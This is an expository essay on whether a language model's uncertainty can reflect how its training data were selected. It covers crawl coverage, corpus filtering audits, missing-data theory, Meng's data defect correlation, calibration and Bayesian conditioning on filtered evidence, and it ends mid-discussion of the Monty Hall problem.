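# Can a Model's Uncertainty Account for How Its Training Data Was Selected?

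## How text is selected before a model learns from it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of writing that can run to trillions of words, mostly copied from the public web. Such a corpus records what people wrote down and put online, which is different from a record of what happened. Researchers write up successful experiments more often than failed ones, companies that survive leave more documents than companies that fold, and a few countries and decades supply most of the pages.

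Statisticians call the process that decides which items enter a dataset the selection mechanism, and they write it as the probability that an item is included, given its characteristics. The target population is the set of things a question is about. If the chance of inclusion varies with what someone wants to know about that population, estimates from the data will be biased in a consistent direction, and collecting more data the same way will not reduce the bias. The question for language models is whether their uncertainty can account for this bias, so that a model trained mostly on accounts of success is suitably unsure about failure. One view is that it cannot, because a sample does not show how it was selected. Another is that developers can include an assumption about the selection in the model. A third possibility, specific to language models, is that a model might correct for selection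 much as a well-read person would, because its training text includes a great deal about the subject.

### From an event to a training example

Before a model can learn the result of a clinical trial, someone has to write it up, and the report has to go online and stay there. If the new drug did no better than a placebo, its sponsor has little reason to publish quickly. Reports that do go online may not stay there. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that about 27% of addresses on German university sites turn over each year.

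Next, a crawler has to fetch the page. Crawlers are programs that follow links and copy what they find. Most open training corpora start from the archive of one of them, Common Crawl, which has scanned the web since 2008. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared the domains that Common Crawl recorded between July and September 2026 with national registries, and found that they included only 13.4% of registered German domains and 23.7% of Slovak ones. Slovakia publishes its whole registry, so Lawenda could also draw 10,000 domains at random. Of the 7,787 that responded, Common Crawl had recorded 2,010. Corpus builders usually pool many years of crawls, so the Slovak figure understates what they reach. But crawls also miss pages within the sites they visit. The German study estimated that crawls devoted entirely to university sites caught, on average, 46% of the pages they could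 have fetched.

Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away, using a file called robots.txt that lists which programs may copy what. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 9.5% of the examined websites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. Refusals explain few of the gaps in the Slovak sample, where only about 160 of the 5,777 unrecorded sites blocked that crawler. They still matter because reputable news sites refuse more often than misinformation sites, so a text's chance of inclusion depends on how reliable it is. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, sorted news sites by the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets for accuracy. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the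 misinformation sites. A crawler can ignore the file, and a new block doesn't affect pages copied earlier, so the effect on any given corpus is hard to estimate.

The people who build the corpus carry out the remaining steps themselves, and few of them publish the details. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception and gives the following counts for web pages.

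| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, adult sites, length, repetition and language (English only) | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After trimming of passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

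Just over 1% of the documents remain. The loss of content is smaller than that figure suggests, because the raw data holds a copy of the same page for each crawl that visited it. Removing copies also changes what frequency means in the corpus. If two hundred sites carry the same agency story about a successful drug, only one copy is kept, whereas two hundred versions written by different journalists can all stay.

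A trial report is more likely to be a PDF, and the Olmo 3 team handled PDFs separately. Its crawler gathered 238 million academic PDFs but did not bypass paywalls, so it missed reports open only to subscribers. The team then discarded non-English files, near-copies, files that tied medical or other private details to a named person, and any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. That left 108 million PDFs. The limits on tables and numbers could easily exclude a dense appendix of trial outcomes, but would not exclude the press release about the same trial.

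Finally, developers give each source a weight. The Olmo team trained many small models on different mixtures, measured how well each one predicted the answers to benchmark questions, and chose the mixture with the best expected score, subject to a cap on how often any source could repeat. Web pages ended up with 76.1% of the text, academic PDFs with 13.6%, code with 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together with 0.04%. No step in this procedure is designed to match how often events happen in the world. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual ideal as a dataset that matches the distribution on which developers will evaluate the model. The survey also notes that most simple filters are hard cut-offs. Some kinds of text therefore have no chance of inclusion, and reweighting the rest cannot restore them.

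### What audits of the filters have found

The best-known audit is by now a historical one. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019 by cutting 1.1 billion English pages to 365 million. One of the filters dropped every page that contained any word from a list of obscenities. It removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of White-aligned pages. Only 31% of a sample of the removed pages were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics, which is less surprising once one knows that the list included the word "sex": a trial report that breaks down its results by age and sex would have gone. Geography was lopsided too. Servers in the United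 States hosted 51.3% of the sampled pages, and Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many as the United States. (Server location is a rough guide to where authors live.)

Language filters remove more text than word lists do. C4 kept a page only if software gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. Dolma, a later corpus, used a threshold of 50%, but its filter still removed 61.7% of web pages, according to Albalak and colleagues.

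More recent audits find similar patterns in newer corpora. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve corpora for African American Language. It made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers filtered strictly for educational content. Most of the sixteen filters they tested kept White Mainstream English at a higher rate than African American Language. The percentages are uncertain, because native speakers confirmed features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the software had labelled.

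Many of these filters measure "quality" by resemblance to a reference collection. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that filters trained on Wikipedia and on OpenWebText tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Such filters also do not reliably remove harmful content. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier based on OpenWebText discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

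In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to judge 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. A word list like the one used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Both rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the difference between them is more informative than their size.

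All these audits count dialects, places and identity terms, which software can label across millions of documents. They show that whether a text is included depends on who wrote it and in what style. They did not measure whether any filter drops reports of failed trials more often than reports of successful ones.

### Names for the gaps

Survivorship bias comes from studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be recorded. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's study of damage to American bombers returning from missions in the Second World War. Planes hit in the most vulnerable places had not come back, so armour was needed where the returning planes had few holes.

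Publication bias means that positive or statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Language model researchers use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. For example, newspapers cover plane crashes more than safe landings, even though safe landings are far more common.

A second set of terms classifies missing data by what a value's chance of being missing depends on. Suppose a public register lists every drug trial and its country, but a researcher can find only some of the results.

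- The results are *missing completely at random* if, say, a disk failure wiped out every tenth file. What remains is a smaller but fair sample.
- They are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on things the researcher can observe. Perhaps results from some countries are harder to find, but within any one country good and bad results are equally likely to turn up. The researcher can then repair the damage by giving more weight to the countries with many gaps.
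- They are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when sponsors shelve trials because the drug failed.

The middle term, "missing at random", is a well-known misnomer, since a pattern that follows national borders is not random. Someone working with a web corpus is usually worse off than this researcher, because no register lists the documents missing from it.

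Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, express the resulting distortion in one line. Let *y* be the outcome, *x* whatever else one knows about a case, and *R* = 1 if the case made it into the data. A model trained on the recorded cases learns

p(*y* | *x*, *R* = 1) = [ P(*R* = 1 | *y*, *x*) / P(*R* = 1 | *x*) ] × p(*y* | *x*).

The last term is the true probability in the population. The fraction in brackets is the bias factor, and it equals 1 only if inclusion does not depend on the outcome among cases with the same *x*. For example, if half of all trials succeed, and 80% of the successes but only 40% of the failures reach the corpus, then 60% of all trials do. The bias factor for success is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, so successes make up two thirds of the recorded trials instead of half.

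### What a model fits, and what counts as its uncertainty

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of a language model's training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that follows in the text. This reduces the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the corpus. With unlimited text and a sufficiently flexible model, that average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training mix.

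Pretraining therefore fits a model to text that has been crawled, filtered, stripped of copies and reweighted. Events described in more of these texts count for more. A successful trial covered in a thousand articles has far more influence on how the model continues "the trial found that the drug" than a failed one with a single registry entry. Companies later tune the model on example answers and human ratings, which changes its behaviour further, but this tuning starts from the frequencies learned in pretraining.

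A model's uncertainty can mean several things. If a user asks whether a certain drug beat placebo, one measure is the probability that the model gives to the token "yes". Another is how widely its answers vary when it is asked the question twenty times, with some randomness in how the program picks words. A third is the confidence the model states, say 70%, when asked how sure it is. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls these kinds of methods logit-based, consistency-based and self-evaluation, and adds a fourth family that uses the model's internal states. The measures can disagree. Pretraining ties token probabilities directly to frequencies in the corpus, while a stated confidence is generated text, which could in principle reflect what the corpus contains about unpublished trials.

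The usual test for these numbers is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability turn out to be right. Calibration is always relative to a set of questions. In the invented example, a model that gives every trial a two-thirds chance of success is perfectly calibrated on the trials in the corpus, but its estimate is 17 percentage points too high for trials in general. A tester who draws the questions from published trials will not detect this error.

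More data does not correct this error. Gruber and colleagues separate estimation uncertainty, which comes from having limited data, from "data uncertainty", which is not knowing how a dataset came about and how it relates to the world. (Beigi and colleagues use "data uncertainty" more loosely, to include ambiguous words and typing errors.) The standard error on the two-thirds figure is about 4.7 percentage points with 100 recorded trials and about half a point with 10,000, but the figure stays 17 points above the true value of one half. An analyst who tracks only estimation uncertainty therefore becomes more certain of the wrong number as the number of trials grows.

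### Whether a web-scale corpus is still a sample

One might object that this applies to surveys of a thousand people but not to corpora of several billion pages. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) quotes an anonymous reviewer who made this objection, arguing that training sets had become so large that "they are the entire data universe", which would leave no selection to worry about.

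Rogers answers that the argument would work only if the training text included all human speech and writing. It does not, and Rogers hopes it never will, for ethical, legal and practical reasons. Anything less is a sample, and its size does not make it representative. People have unequal access to technology and unequal means of defending their privacy and copyright, and huge volumes of speech are on closed platforms such as Facebook.

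Measurements made since then support Rogers. Common Crawl had recorded about a quarter of the working Slovak sites that Lawenda drew at random. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes the web as too large and changeable to list in full at any moment, and only 58% of 194.9 billion page captures in Common Crawl's archive yielded at least 500 characters of usable text.

The reviewer has a point about one type of question. Rogers grants that a corpus of the articles Reddit users share is a representative sample if the aim is to model those users' outlook. Someone who wants to know how the open web writes about drug trials could say much the same of a large crawl. A question about the trials themselves has a different target population, and even a complete archive of human writing would be missing any result that nobody wrote up.

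## The case that a sample cannot reveal how it was selected

Suppose the sponsors of 1,000 new drug trials have published 100 of them, of which 90 were successes. An analyst who has only the published reports wants to know what share of all 1,000 trials succeeded. At least two very different histories could have produced those reports.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that succeeded | 900 | 180 |
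| Trials that failed | 100 | 820 |
| Chance that a sponsor publishes a success | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that a sponsor publishes a failure | 10% | about 1.2% |
| Published successes | 90 | 90 |
| Published failures | 10 | 10 |

In world A, publication does not depend on results, and the 90% success rate in the journals is also the true rate. In world B, fewer than one drug in five works, and sponsors leave nearly all the failures unpublished. The analyst has the same 100 reports in both worlds. A statistical method is a rule for getting from data to a conclusion, so it has to give the same conclusion in both. Training a language model also follows such a rule. The same files, processed with the same random settings, produce the same model, with the same token probabilities and stated confidence.

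Many other worlds fit the record exactly as well as A and B do. Let θ be the true success rate, *s* the chance that a sponsor publishes a success, and *q* the chance that a sponsor publishes a failure. Published successes then make up a fraction θ*s* of all trials, and published failures (1 − θ)*q*. The record fixes these two products at 0.09 and 0.01, which leaves two equations for three unknowns. Any θ between 9% and 99% satisfies both equations if *s* = 0.09/θ and *q* = 0.01/(1 − θ).

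Statisticians say that the data do not identify θ, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not settle its value. In *Sufficient Identification Conditions and Semiparametric Estimation under Missing Not at Random Mechanisms*, Guo, Zhao and Nabi (2023) define a failure of identification as a case where at least two models agree about the observed data but disagree about the complete data.

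Bayesian reasoning does not solve this problem. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each, and here that ratio is 1. Someone who thought world B twice as likely as world A before reading the reports should still think so afterwards. If this person ends up suitably unsure about θ, that doubt was already there before they read the reports. On this view, a model can be uncertain about selection only if the uncertainty comes from somewhere other than the selected reports.

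### When selection can be left out

Plenty of analyses ignore selection and come out right. The statistician Donald Rubin worked out when this is safe. According to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, a Bayesian analyst, or one who relies on the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis), can leave out the selection mechanism on two conditions:

- The unpublished results are missing at random, so that among comparable trials success does not affect the chance of publication.
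- The parameters are distinct. Learning how sponsors decide what to publish would tell the analyst nothing about how often drugs work.

Selection that meets both conditions is called ignorable. For methods that judge an estimate by its behavior over repeated samples, Rubin replaced distinctness with a stricter condition, roughly that the pattern of gaps does not depend on the observed values either. He also showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the mechanism always gives correct inferences.

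The first condition holds in world A but not in world B. In world B, sponsors publish 50% of successes and 10% of trials overall, so the bias factor introduced earlier is 5, and a true success rate of 18% appears as a published rate of 90%. Weighting the reports by country, year or type of drug would remove only as much of this error as those variables explain.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that there is no general way to test the first condition by comparing how well two models fit the data, one in which publication depends on the result and one in which it does not. Any fitted model in which data are missing not at random can be split into two parts. The first describes the observed values and the pattern of gaps, and the second describes the missing values given the observed ones.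 Only the first part can be checked against the data. Replacing the second part with what "missing at random" would imply produces a new model that fits the observed data exactly as well but makes different predictions about everything unobserved.

Applying this recipe to world B produces world A. The recipe keeps the 90 successes and 10 failures on record and assumes that the 900 unpublished trials succeeded at the same 90% rate, for a total of 900 successes. An analyst can still test one selection mechanism against another within a chosen family of models, but cannot confirm from the data that the family is the right one.

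Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey the Slovenian government ran a month before the country's plebiscite on independence. Many respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence or would vote. The share of people who would turn out and vote yes is 69.4% if every such answer is counted as a no, and 90.4% if every one is counted as a yes. Nine models of why people said "don't know" gave estimates from about 74% to 89%. Four of them fit the observed answers perfectly but filled in the missing ones differently. All four have the same at-random counterpart, which gives 89.2%.

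The actual result was 88.5%, so the at-random assumption did well, and Molenberghs and colleagues treat this as a reason to start from that assumption. But this evidence came from the plebiscite, and the survey could not have provided it. There is also less reason to expect selection on the answer among undecided voters than among sponsors whose drug has failed.

Knowing the general shape of the selection may not be enough either. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (Miao, Ding and Geng, 2015) gives an example with two models. In one, the values follow a bell curve centred on 1, and higher values are more likely to enter the data. In the other, the curve is centred on 2, and higher values are less likely to enter. The curves have the same spread, and both selection rules follow an S-shaped (logistic) formula. The observed data have exactly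 the same distribution in both cases, even though the curves' averages differ by one standard deviation.

### How far the answer can move

The usual standard error for the published success rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. That interval accounts for chance variation in which 100 trials were published, assuming they were selected at random.

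Without the assumption, the interval is far wider. The economist Charles Manski is known for working out what data imply when an analyst assumes nothing about the missing part. The method fills in the missing values with the worst possible outcomes, then with the best. If all 900 unpublished trials failed, the true success rate is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. If all 900 succeeded, it is 990 in 1,000, or 99%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of this interval always equals the share of missing cases, here 90%.

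Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks the standard error but doesn't narrow the bounds. If 10,000 of 100,000 trials are published, and 90% of those published are again successes, the bounds are still 9% and 99%. They would narrow only if sponsors published a larger share of their trials. For a web corpus, which has no register of what is missing, the bounds approach 0% and 100% as the number of possible unrecorded cases grows.

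The range can be narrow enough to be useful when few cases are missing. In *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) used a United States survey of 6,812 young people, randomly sampled in 1979, to estimate how many had jobs in 1991. About 18% of the sample did not answer, and 78% of those who did were employed. The bounds on the employment rate for the whole population were therefore 64% and 82%. The standard errors of the two bounds were about half a percentage point each, so sampling error added much less uncertainty than the missing answers did. Horowitz and Manski concluded that missing answers normally matter more than sampling error unless the sample is very small or nearly everyone responds.

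They also checked what the survey's official weights implied. The weights raised the estimate to 79.6%, which can be right only if 86.7% of the people who did not answer had jobs. Other researchers had found lower employment among people who dropped out of the survey. Someone using the weights would have relied on an unstated assumption about the people who did not answer.

The worst-case bounds of 9% and 99% cover every success rate that is possible without assumptions about the 900 unpublished trials. Horowitz and Manski present such bounds as common ground for researchers who disagree about which assumptions to make. The bounds may seem too cautious, since nobody believes that all 900 trials succeeded, but they are not a forecast and do not treat every rate in the range as equally plausible. Anyone who reports a narrower range has made an assumption about the unpublished trials and can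 be asked what it was.

### An identity for the error

Manski's bounds give the possible range of the error. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) gives an identity for the error's exact size, in terms of how strongly inclusion in the sample correlates with the quantity being measured.

Number the trials in the population from 1 to *N*. Let *G* be 1 for a trial that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, and let *R* be 1 for a published trial and 0 for an unpublished one. The published share is *f*, which is the average of *R*. The success rate among published trials is the average of *R* × *G* divided by the average of *R*. Subtracting the true success rate gives

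error = [average(*RG*) − average(*R*) × average(*G*)] / *f* = covariance(*R*, *G*) / *f*.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because *R* takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting this in gives

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of *G* and ρ is the correlation between *R* and *G* across the whole population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The other two factors measure how much of the population is missing and how much the trials differ from one another. The identity is plain algebra and holds for any dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded values are accurate.

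In world A, ρ is zero and so is the error. In world B, the published rate is 72 points too high, √(0.9/0.1) is 3, and σ is √(0.18 × 0.82), or about 0.384. Dividing 0.72 by 3 × 0.384 gives a correlation ρ of about 0.62. That is close to the maximum of 0.71 possible with these totals, which would occur only if sponsors published only successes.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same average error. It is approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by ρ². For world B this comes to 0.28, so the 100 published reports give a less accurate estimate than one trial drawn at random. An analyst who drew one trial at random and guessed 0% or 100% from its result would have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 38 points, while the published record is off by 72.

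An analyst cannot compute the correlation ρ from the sample, because every item in it has *R* = 1 and a correlation requires both variables to vary. Meng adds a more general reason. If some technique could estimate ρ from the sample, the analyst could use the identity to calculate the error, subtract it, and recover the truth without knowing anything about the selection, but the two worlds show that this is impossible.

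If the correlation stays fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the population size, so even a very small correlation produces a large error in a large population. Random sampling prevents this by shrinking the correlation as the population grows. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, it would keep ρ near 0.00008, and Meng writes that reaching such a value without random sampling "requires a miracle".

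Meng compared answers to a large election survey with the votes later cast, and estimated that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support was about −0.005. Even with a correlation this small, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a simple random sample would draw a confidence interval extending about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, but the true value would be about 76 standard errors away.

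### A survey with a known answer

People rarely learn the true value afterwards, but they did in the United States' COVID-19 vaccination campaign, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared that count with three surveys of American adults.

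| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate of first doses, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The Delphi–Facebook survey recruited people through their Facebook feeds. In April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10, yet its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and were centred on the wrong number. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and lent tablets to members without internet access. Its intervals were much wider and contained the CDC's official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's count was also flawed, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still be between 14 and 20 points too high.

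Some of the error came from differences in education. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and they were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points in the Facebook survey, which did not adjust for education. The Census survey did adjust for education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond even within the groups the survey adjusted for. The data were therefore missing not at random, and nobody could have measured the resulting error without the CDC's count.

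### Why calibration on held-out text does not expose the problem

Developers check a language model on held-out text, which they set aside before training. This text went through the same selection as the training data, so it has the same weakness as test questions drawn from published trials. A model that gives success a probability of 90% looks perfectly calibrated in both worlds.

A held-out test can even give the wrong answer a better score. Suppose that world B is the real one, and that a model gives each trial an 18% chance of success, the true rate for all trials. Its average loss on published reports, the −log *p* that pretraining reduces, would be about 1.56 (using natural logarithms). The loss of a model that predicts 90% would be about 0.33. Pretraining on such reports therefore pushes a model's predictions away from the true rate and towards the published one. This is correct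 if the task is to predict published reports, but it becomes an error when a user takes the number as an answer about all trials.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection between pretraining and calibration precise. The paper takes all the texts to which a model assigns more than a certain probability, and compares how often the model produces texts from that set with how often they occur in the training distribution. If the two frequencies differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would reduce its loss, so training tends to close the gap. A pretrained model may well be calibrated to its training distribution in this sense, but the result does not show whether that distribution matches the world.

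Held-out questions written by people who know about unpublished trials would be a different matter. Such questions bring in information from outside the sample.

### What facts seen only once can and cannot estimate

A well-known method, devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, estimates what a sample has missed using only the sample. It divides the number of items that appear exactly once by the total number of observations. The result estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be something not seen before.

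Suppose we remove one observation at random from a sample of 1,000. If it appeared only once, it would have been new to someone who had seen just the other 999. The share of observations that appear only once is therefore the chance that the removed one would have been new, and it should be close to the chance that the next observation will be new.

Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from patterns. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthday facts in further text of the same kind will be new. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument to questions and answers, and conclude that a calibrated model will get at least about that share of such facts wrong after pretraining.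 The estimate is accurate for any distribution, and its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

The missing mass is the share of future samples from the same distribution that would be new. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, also defines it relative to the distribution of documents. A trial that no sponsor ever writes up has zero probability in that distribution and adds nothing to the missing mass. The missing mass therefore only appears to contradict the claim that a sample contains no information about its own gaps.

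Suppose that journalists and reviewers write so much about the 100 published trials that each one appears in the corpus at least twice. Because no trial appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. Zero is correct as an estimate of what more text from the same sources would add, but 900 of the 1,000 trials are still missing from the corpus.

The estimate also depends on how developers process the text. After a filter removes the copies of a news agency story, a fact that appeared on many sites may appear only once. So the share of facts seen once can help a developer judge how many new facts further crawling would find, but it does not measure how much of the world the sources leave out.

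### What assumptions can restore

Critics of this view can accept the mathematics and reply that analysts usually have some outside knowledge, and that even a modest amount helps a great deal. If the analyst learned that sponsors publish half of their successes, the success rate would be 0.09/0.5, or 18%. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition that every kind of item must have some chance of inclusion, and the analyst must be able to work out that chance from the observed data together with the assumptions. The true distribution is then the observed one divided by the chance of inclusion.

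Weaker knowledge also helps. If we assume only that sponsors are at least as likely to publish a success as a failure, the upper bound in the example falls from 99% to 90%. If we also assume that they publish at least 2% of their failures, the 10 published failures imply at most 500 failures in total, so the success rate must be at least 50%. If they publish at least 5%, the rate must be at least 80%. The lower bound is very sensitive to the share of failures that sponsors publish, which the published reports do not contain, but someone who has studied drug companies might have a fair idea of it.

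The mathematical results on identification follow the same pattern. An analyst can distinguish the two bell curves that Miao and colleagues could not tell apart once she knows whether high values are more or less likely to enter the data. Guo and colleagues describe another method, which uses a "shadow variable". This variable is known for every case and is related to the outcome, but has no further effect on inclusion once the outcome is fixed. Results from earlier animal studies could serve as a shadow variable if sponsors decide what to publish based only on the result of the human trial.

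Some of these solutions depend on fine details of the assumed selection process. Miao and colleagues found that a bell-curve model is always identified if the selection follows one common S-shaped curve, the probit, but may not be if it follows another, the logistic. The two curves look almost the same on a graph and differ mainly in how fast they fall towards zero, where there are hardly any data. Assuming one curve rather than the other can therefore settle the answer without giving much reason to believe it. *Inference with Imputed Data* states more generally that "there is no panacea for missing data", because the credible assumptions vary from case to case.

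Meng suggests a more empirical source of assumptions, the results of past elections. After an election, analysts can calculate the data defect correlation for each state and use these values as a starting estimate for the next election. They still cannot tell from the new sample alone how it was selected, but other samples with known errors can guide their assumptions. This is the most promising of the replies for a language model, because its training text covers many such cases.

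### What comparisons can survive

Another reply is that many questions are about differences rather than levels, which may be impossible to recover. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, re-examined the Facebook vaccine survey. Between February and May 2021, its typical error for the US vaccination rate was about 13 percentage points, and its median effective sample size was 15. For the week-to-week change in that rate, the typical error was 0.7 percentage points and the effective sample size about 10,000. The survey also estimated the gap between men and women better than the overall rate, with an effective sample size of about 2,000, although it understated the gap.

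The same held in India, where the survey overestimated the vaccination rate by 39 percentage points in a typical week. With that error, about 25,000 responses estimated the rate only as accurately as a random sample of two would. They estimated week-to-week changes as accurately as a random sample of about 1,900.

Subtraction explains these results, because if a survey is 13 points too high in two consecutive weeks, the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. But it cancels only to the extent that the bias stays constant. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey overstated the rise over the whole period by more than ten points. This is compatible with the good weekly results, since an error of 0.7 points a week adds up to almost ten points over fourteen weeks.

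If publication favours successes by the same factor in two fields, an analyst can learn the ratio of their true odds of success from published trials without knowing the factor. Publication multiplies the odds of success by *s*/*q*, which is 41 in world B. The true odds there are 180 to 820, or 0.22, and the published odds are 9. Suppose that published heart trials have odds of 9 and published cancer trials have odds of 3. If the factor is 41 in both fields, the true odds also differ by a factor of three, with success rates of 18% and about 7%. Miao and colleagues proved a similar result for their bell-curve models, in which the data always identify how the average outcome changes with an observed variable, even where they do not identify the level of that average.

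A model trained on such reports could therefore be right that heart drugs succeed more often than cancer drugs, but far too optimistic about both. The comparison depends on sponsors in the two fields being equally selective. If cancer sponsors favoured successes by a factor of 150 instead of 41, cancer trials would have published odds of 11 and would look more successful than heart trials despite being less successful.

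## The case for writing the selection into the model

A Bayesian would say that the analyst with 100 published reports leaves out part of the evidence by saying only that 90 of the 100 trials succeeded. The full evidence is that sponsors chose which reports to publish, and they published 90 successes and 10 failures. An analyst who knows something about how sponsors choose can include that knowledge in the likelihood, and the same reports then support a different conclusion.

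In world B, publication multiplies the odds of success by 41, the ratio of the two publication rates. If that ratio is known, dividing the published odds of 9 by 41 gives the true odds, which correspond to a success rate of 18%. With the same published odds, the success rate would be 90% if the ratio were 1 and 50% if it were 9. An analyst who is unsure of the ratio can include it in the model as an unknown quantity, so that the estimated success rate reflects this uncertainty, which a model of the reports alone would leave out.

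### Conditioning on how the evidence arrived

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) states this view informally. In its example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to mention. He works through three possible rules and gets very different answers.

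| The speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and say how they landed | 89% |
| Name three heads at random if there are at least three | 59% |
| Name every head | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker chose in advance which flips to report, the listener has learned of three heads, and the odds are 8 to 1. If the speaker names every head, the listener can also infer seven tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. If the speaker looks for three heads to name, they will usually find them with either coin, so the announcement carries little information.

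Yudkowsky also imagines a salesperson who argues that a box contains a diamond and may say only true things, but can choose which ones. In a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky wrote that the listener's probability of a diamond should rise with each good point and then drop when the salesperson stops, because stopping shows there are no more to make. A listener who knows what the speaker would have said can treat silence as evidence. In the essay, Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome facts, since a true statement from a one-sided source is still evidence.

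The Monty Hall puzzle is the standard worked example. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the other two have goats behind them. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a different door with a goat behind it, and chooses at random if both other doors have goats. This time the host opens door 3. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

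Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* distinguishes two ways to set up the Monty Hall calculation. The "naive space" lists only the car's possible locations. Each has a probability of 1/3, and removing door 3 leaves doors 1 and 2 with 1/2 each, so switching seems pointless. The "sophisticated space" lists every combination of the car's location and the host's action.

| Car's location | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
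|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The host opened door 3, so only the right-hand column remains. Its entries add up to 1/2. Dividing by that total gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 and door 2 a probability of 2/3, so the contestant should switch.

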